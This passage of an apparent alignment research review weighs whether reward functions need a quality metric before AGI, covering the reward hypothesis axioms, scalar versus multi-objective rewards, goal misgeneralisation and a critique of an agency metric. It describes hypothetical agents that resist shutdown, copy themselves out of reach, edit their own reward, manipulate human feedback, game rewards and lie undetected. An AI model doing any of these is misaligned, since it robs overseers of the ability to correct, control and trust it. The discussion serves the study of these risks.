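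None of these works says that a metric must exist before AGI. Skalse and colleagues come closest in the STARC paper, where they call the lack of good ways to quantify differences between rewards "one of the roadblocks" to better theoretical guarantees for reward learning. This claim does not settle whether anyone can build AGI, or build it safely, without those guarantees.

In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes comes close to calling for such a measure by urging researchers to look for reward functions, if any exist, that would not produce ruthless, power-seeking agents. Byrnes proposes testing each candidate by having its proposer write it down in enough detail for critics to work out how an agent could exploit it, but this test doesn't produce a number.

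The fourth step, then, does not follow directly from the third. If trial and error becomes too dangerous, developers need another basis for confidence before training, but a score for the reward function is only one possibility. Leike and colleagues list five ways to establish trust in an agent: design choices, testing, interpretability (examining the agent's internal workings), formal verification and theoretical guarantees. A reward metric could contribute to several of these, but developers might also limit what the agent can do, or inspect the agent itself.

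### When trial and error stops working

Byrnes describes how developers deal with bad rewards now. They train the agent and watch what it does. If they don't like its behavior, they switch it off, change the reward or the environment, and try again. For example, if an agent in the boat-racing game Coast Runners collects points by going round in circles, they can start rewarding it for passing waypoints along the course.

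Byrnes expects this to work well for some time and then fail abruptly. An agent that plans well enough will treat being switched off as an obstacle to avoid, and might behave well until it has copied itself somewhere its developers can't reach. Earlier agents might give warning signs, such as clumsy attempts at deception, but Byrnes predicts that developers would train those away too and think they had solved the problem.

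Silver and Sutton see trial and error as a strength. In their proposal, a neural network combines measurable signals into a reward that suits the user's goal, and the user's feedback adjusts the combination over time. If an agent rewarded for making paperclips began to alarm people, their concern would change its reward long before it used up the Earth's resources. Silver and Sutton compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for each other, and acknowledge that neither process guarantees perfect alignment. They add that physical experiments take time, which may slow an agent's attempts to improve itself.

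Byrnes replies that the agent could game any of these rewards. If it earns reward for steps recorded on a fitness tracker, it can strap the tracker to a paint shaker. If it earns reward for signs of human happiness, it can force or alter people to produce them. Letting the system choose among combinations of 100 such signals doesn't help if every combination is dangerous. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) identifies a related problem. When an agent maximises a reward that people are still teaching it, it can also optimise their feedback, possibly by manipulating them.

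Neither side offers an experiment that settles the question. Silver and Sutton's position requires people to notice every serious failure while they can still reverse it, so a single failure noticed too late would be enough to prove Byrnes right. Byrnes's position is therefore easier to defend for an agent with wide access to the world. For an agent that recommends music or plays board games, trial and error may remain good enough however capable it becomes.

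A metric doesn't fully avoid the problem either, because researchers have to check that it works, normally by training agents on the rewards they have scored. If training a very capable agent on a bad reward is too dangerous, so is this check. Trust in the metric would then have to rest on theorems, or on the assumption that results from weaker agents carry over to more capable ones.

### Can a reward express any goal?

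The argument assumes that a right reward exists. Under Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, observes that whether this is true depends on what counts as a goal.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles on histories. They prove that a reward function can express such a goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

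| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | If A is better than B, a gamble between A and C is better than the same gamble between B and C |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
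| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor that depends only on that step |

The first four are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee a utility u for every history, so that the better of two gambles is the one with the higher average utility. An agent with unlimited memory could already receive a reward for each step equal to the change in u. The fifth axiom is needed if the reward may depend only on the latest step. The utility of a step t followed by a history h is then

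u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may vary from step to step. The first step adds a fixed amount and shrinks the rest, so it can never reverse the order of two continuations.

This explains why no reward could capture the earlier task of turning the same way at every junction. The robot's designers prefer another left after a left turn and another right after a right turn, so the first step reverses the order of their preferences.

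Abel and colleagues introduced this type of counterexample in 2021 in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, which also contains another type, about situations that never arise. Suppose a warehouse robot never goes outside, but its designers will accept it only if it would stop at red lights if it did. No reward can rank this robot above one that also stays inside but would ignore the lights, because the two do exactly the same things. Bowling and colleagues exclude such goals by assuming that policies that produce the same histories are equally good.

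Designers may still care about the difference, for the same reason that proxy P was a bad reward for the parcel robot even when every customer was at home. They can account for it by giving the unusual situation some probability in the environment, so that the two policies produce different histories.

Hard limits are a more serious exception. Suppose a courier robot can ride fast, which scores 1 for speed and −1 for safety, or slowly, which scores 0 for speed and 1 for safety. Its designers want as much speed as possible, provided that the average safety score is at least 0. Always riding fast breaks this rule, so they prefer a robot that rides fast half the time. But if each policy is mixed half and half with riding slowly, the robot that always rode fast now does so half the time, and the other does so a quarter of the time. Both mixtures obey the rule, so the designers now prefer the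 first because it is faster. This reversal violates independence, so no reward function can express the designers' preferences.

A heavy penalty for unsafe riding would approximate the limit, but a large enough gain in speed would outweigh the penalty. If the designers want a limit that no gain in speed can override, they have no single true reward. They then couldn't use the distances in the EPIC and STARC papers to measure how far a proposed reward is from the true one.

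### Is one number enough?

Vamplew and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that combining every objective into a single number (a scalar) restricts the behaviour an agent can learn, and that building AGI around such a reward creates an unacceptable risk of unsafe or unethical conduct. They prefer agents that keep several objectives separate.

For example, a robot might have three routes to choose from. The fast route scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, the safe route scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and the balanced route scores 4 for both. If the robot's reward is a weighted average of the two scores, the balanced route is always worth 4, while the better of the other two is worth at least 5. Therefore, no choice of weights makes the robot take the balanced route.

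For a single choice, the designers could instead use the lower of the two scores as the reward, which gives 0, 4 and 0. But they might want to maximize the lower of the two daily totals, and a reward for each trip can't express that unless the state includes both totals. So the limit comes partly from what the reward can depend on, rather than from its being one number.

Silver and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, writing that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes towards risk. Bowling and colleagues cite a proof that rewards with several components can express more goals than a single reward can, but note that each additional goal violates at least one of the axioms. I don't think this weakens Vamplew and colleagues' argument much, since the courier's safety limit also violates an axiom and is still a sensible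 thing to want.

Risk is a similar case. Suppose a coin toss gives an agent 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses another 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of what the coin gave always gives a total of 1. Someone who subtracts more than twice the variance from the average will prefer the second policy, but a reward that ignores the coin toss can't produce that policy. Again, adding the earlier result to the state solves the problem.

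Keeping objectives separate helps with measurement whether or not one accepts the axioms. Suppose speed accounts for 95 of the 100 points between the best and worst true returns, and safety for the other 5. A proxy that ignores safety can lose at most 5 of those points by doing so, so it will look good by any measure that tracks this loss, even though it could lose every point for safety. That rating is right if safety is worth only 5 points, but designers seldom know such weights that precisely. A separate score for safety would expose the omission.

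### Does a good reward produce a good agent?

Even a perfect reward function might not produce an agent with the right goals. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Ngo, 2022) distinguishes the goals a policy learns from the reward function used to train it. The reward function shapes those goals, but they ultimately depend on how the policy represents the world.

The parcel robot can fail in this way. Suppose it trains on the true reward, but only with customers who are at home. It quickly learns to hand over every parcel, so it may get little practice at choosing between the neighbour and the road. When a customer is out, it could drop the parcel in the road, even though its reward function was at distance zero from the true one. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that the agent has learned something that fits its training but leads to the wrong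 behaviour in a new situation.

Byrnes explains how a problem could arise in agents that plan. Such an agent usually chooses a plan using a learned value function, which estimates how much reward the plan will bring. The reward function scores the plan only afterwards. Training brings the estimates closer to the scores, but they can still differ for plans unlike anything the agent has tried. If the agent chooses a plan to copy itself to another computer or to edit its own reward function, a low score afterwards comes too late to prevent it.

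Byrnes gives the example of an addictive drug. The brain's reward system would respond strongly to it, but many people refuse to try it because they don't want to become addicted. Some people with an addiction take medicine that blocks the drug's effect, which amounts to editing their own reward function. This is sensible for the person, but a programmer who relies on the reward function to control an agent would be alarmed if the agent did the same.

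Leike and colleagues describe a broader "reward-result gap", which also includes ordinary failures to learn, such as when the reward is sparse. They suggest that the reward model might have to compensate for a particular agent's weaknesses, for example by steering it away from unsafe states. The best reward for that agent would then differ from the true reward, as in Shang and colleagues' results on learning speed.

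The reward still matters. Reversing the sign of the reward for winning a board game would make the same algorithm learn to lose. In Byrnes's account, training that fits an agent's motives more closely to the reward is also dangerous, because the agent then exploits every error in the reward. Stopping training early leaves motives that depend more on accidents of training. The two problems could in theory cancel out, but Byrnes thinks this is unlikely. The quality of the reward therefore matters more as the agent's motives come to match it.

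The gap also limits what a metric can detect. *Reward Function Design* discusses rewards that depend only on visible behaviour. Under such a reward, a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for being caught lying, because it applies only when someone notices the lie. Human rankings have the same limitation. If the people who rank an agent's behaviour miss its successful lies, a reward model that ignores those lies will match their rankings perfectly and score 1 on the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient.

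### Capability without a metric

The argument fails if "needed" means that nobody could build AGI without a metric. Silver and colleagues suggest that intelligence may emerge under many rewards. Their example is an agent that gets a reward of 1 each time it collects a round pebble. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually run a pebble company. Few people would call this a good reward, but maximizing it in a complex enough world could still require a great deal of intelligence.

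The history of the field also suggests that such a measure isn't needed first. Developers have trained very capable language models on imperfect reward models, with no agreed way to measure how imperfect those reward models were. AlphaZero and AlphaProof are weaker evidence, because their rewards were almost exactly what the designers wanted and so don't show that a flawed reward is good enough. AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi from a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, generated about a hundred million proofs by interacting with a formal proving system.

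Byrnes accepts this point and finds it worrying. In Byrnes's view, the lack of a safe reward function will not stop anyone from building powerful agents that beat benchmarks and make a lot of money. One reader replied that developers might have to solve reward hacking anyway to reach extreme capabilities. Byrnes answered that flagrant lying and cheating are easy to notice, so developers can correct them in the usual way.

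This exchange suggests that, without a metric, faults in a reward would persist if they appear only when an agent is unsupervised or unusually powerful. Developers have less reason, and less opportunity, to fix these than faults that make a product visibly worse.

The case for measuring a reward function beforehand is strongest for its alignment with the designers' goal, which affects the agent's reliability. Capability depends on whether an agent can learn from its reward, and Silver and colleagues say that learning over a long stream of experience is impossible without intermediate feedback. But an agent that learns nothing from its reward fails early and harmlessly, so trial and error is usually a good enough test of learning speed. Trial and error can miss a reward that teaches the wrong thing, because the resulting agent may still be impressive.

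### Distance from an ideal agent

Measuring alignment requires something to compare the reward with. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, March 2026) proposes a single ideal objective, though its purpose is to detect mesa-optimisers, which are parts of a trained system that pursue goals of their own. The ideal agent combines two drives. Curiosity leads it towards situations it predicts badly, and empowerment leads it to keep many options open, each with a predictable result. Kapelko turns the objective of the system under study into a reward function and uses STARC to measure how far that function is from the ideal.

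The result would indicate how agentic an objective is, not how good it is. An objective close to the ideal might be concerning, because an agent that values control and options for their own sake may resist interference.

The proposal also has technical problems. Kapelko states that if a system's behaviour is optimal for some reward, the reward inferred from that behaviour is close to it in the STARC sense. The parcel robot is a counterexample, because the true reward and P both make handing over the parcel the best choice, yet their STARC distance is 1.19 out of a maximum of 2. The paper also confuses signs, describing an agent that seeks out prediction errors and maximises empowerment but defining agency as minimising a weighted sum of the two. With positive weights, that is the opposite objective, and STARC puts opposite rewards as far apart as possible. Finally, STARC compares fixed reward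 functions, but curiosity depends on what the agent can already predict, which changes as it learns.

Kapelko concludes that agency is likely to emerge spontaneously in large models, based partly on a calculation that a network with 20 layers and ten billion parameters could represent the agentic function with an error of about 10⁻³⁶⁰. But the formula used gives the minimum network size for a given error. It shows that a network of that size cannot achieve a smaller error, not that training would get close to this one. Kapelko reports no experiments and concedes that the definition of agency rests on "rather weak formal grounds".

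*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, 2024) offers a better-developed way to study agency. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, applies to a known utility function or to a class of possible ones, so it doesn't require one ideal objective. MacDermott also gives and tests algorithms for computing it in Markov decision processes. But a system can be strongly directed towards a terrible goal, so this measure can't replace a comparison with what the designers want.

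### What could serve as the reference?

A general agent should pursue whatever goal its user gives it. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006) points out that building a known goal into an agent limits it to that goal. The reference for a general agent would therefore have to be a rule that takes a request, such as "help me learn Spanish", and returns a suitable reward function. A measure would have to cover a distribution of requests as well as of situations. Even if the average over a thousand requests were excellent, the reward could be disastrous for one of them.

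*AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) argues that designing a fixed utility function for a complex real-world goal is extremely difficult or impossible, so any general agent will have to use a learned one. The reference would then probably also be a learned model, and developers would need to know how large its errors are, including for requests nobody has made yet.

In a comment on *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes asks why anyone who could write the desired motivation perfectly as code would still need a reward function, instead of putting the motivation directly into the agent's planner. This also raises the question of what a perfect reference would be for. One answer is that a reference can be too slow or expensive for training and still be useful for checking a reward model, as long as it is more trustworthy than the model. For example, a panel of experts might need a week to judge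 one business plan, which is far too slow for training but fast enough to check a few hundred of the model's scores.

Leike and colleagues suggest training agents on simpler tasks, then using them as assistants to help people evaluate tasks they can't judge unaided. To judge a novel written by an agent, for example, a person could rely on assistants that summarise the plot and check the grammar. These assistants would be easier to train because their work is easier to judge. Repeating the process could produce references for increasingly difficult tasks. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the assistants' mistakes would grow from one round to the next or die out.

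A partial reference is more realistic in the near term. People who could never agree on a complete reward for a personal assistant might still agree on some emails it should never send, just as nearly everyone agrees that a parked car is better than a crashed one. Developers can check before any training whether a reward model scores these outcomes below doing nothing, and a failure is a good reason not to proceed. A pass is a much weaker reason to proceed, because a list drawn up in advance is least likely to cover strategies that people have overlooked, which are the ones Silver and Sutton want agents to discover.
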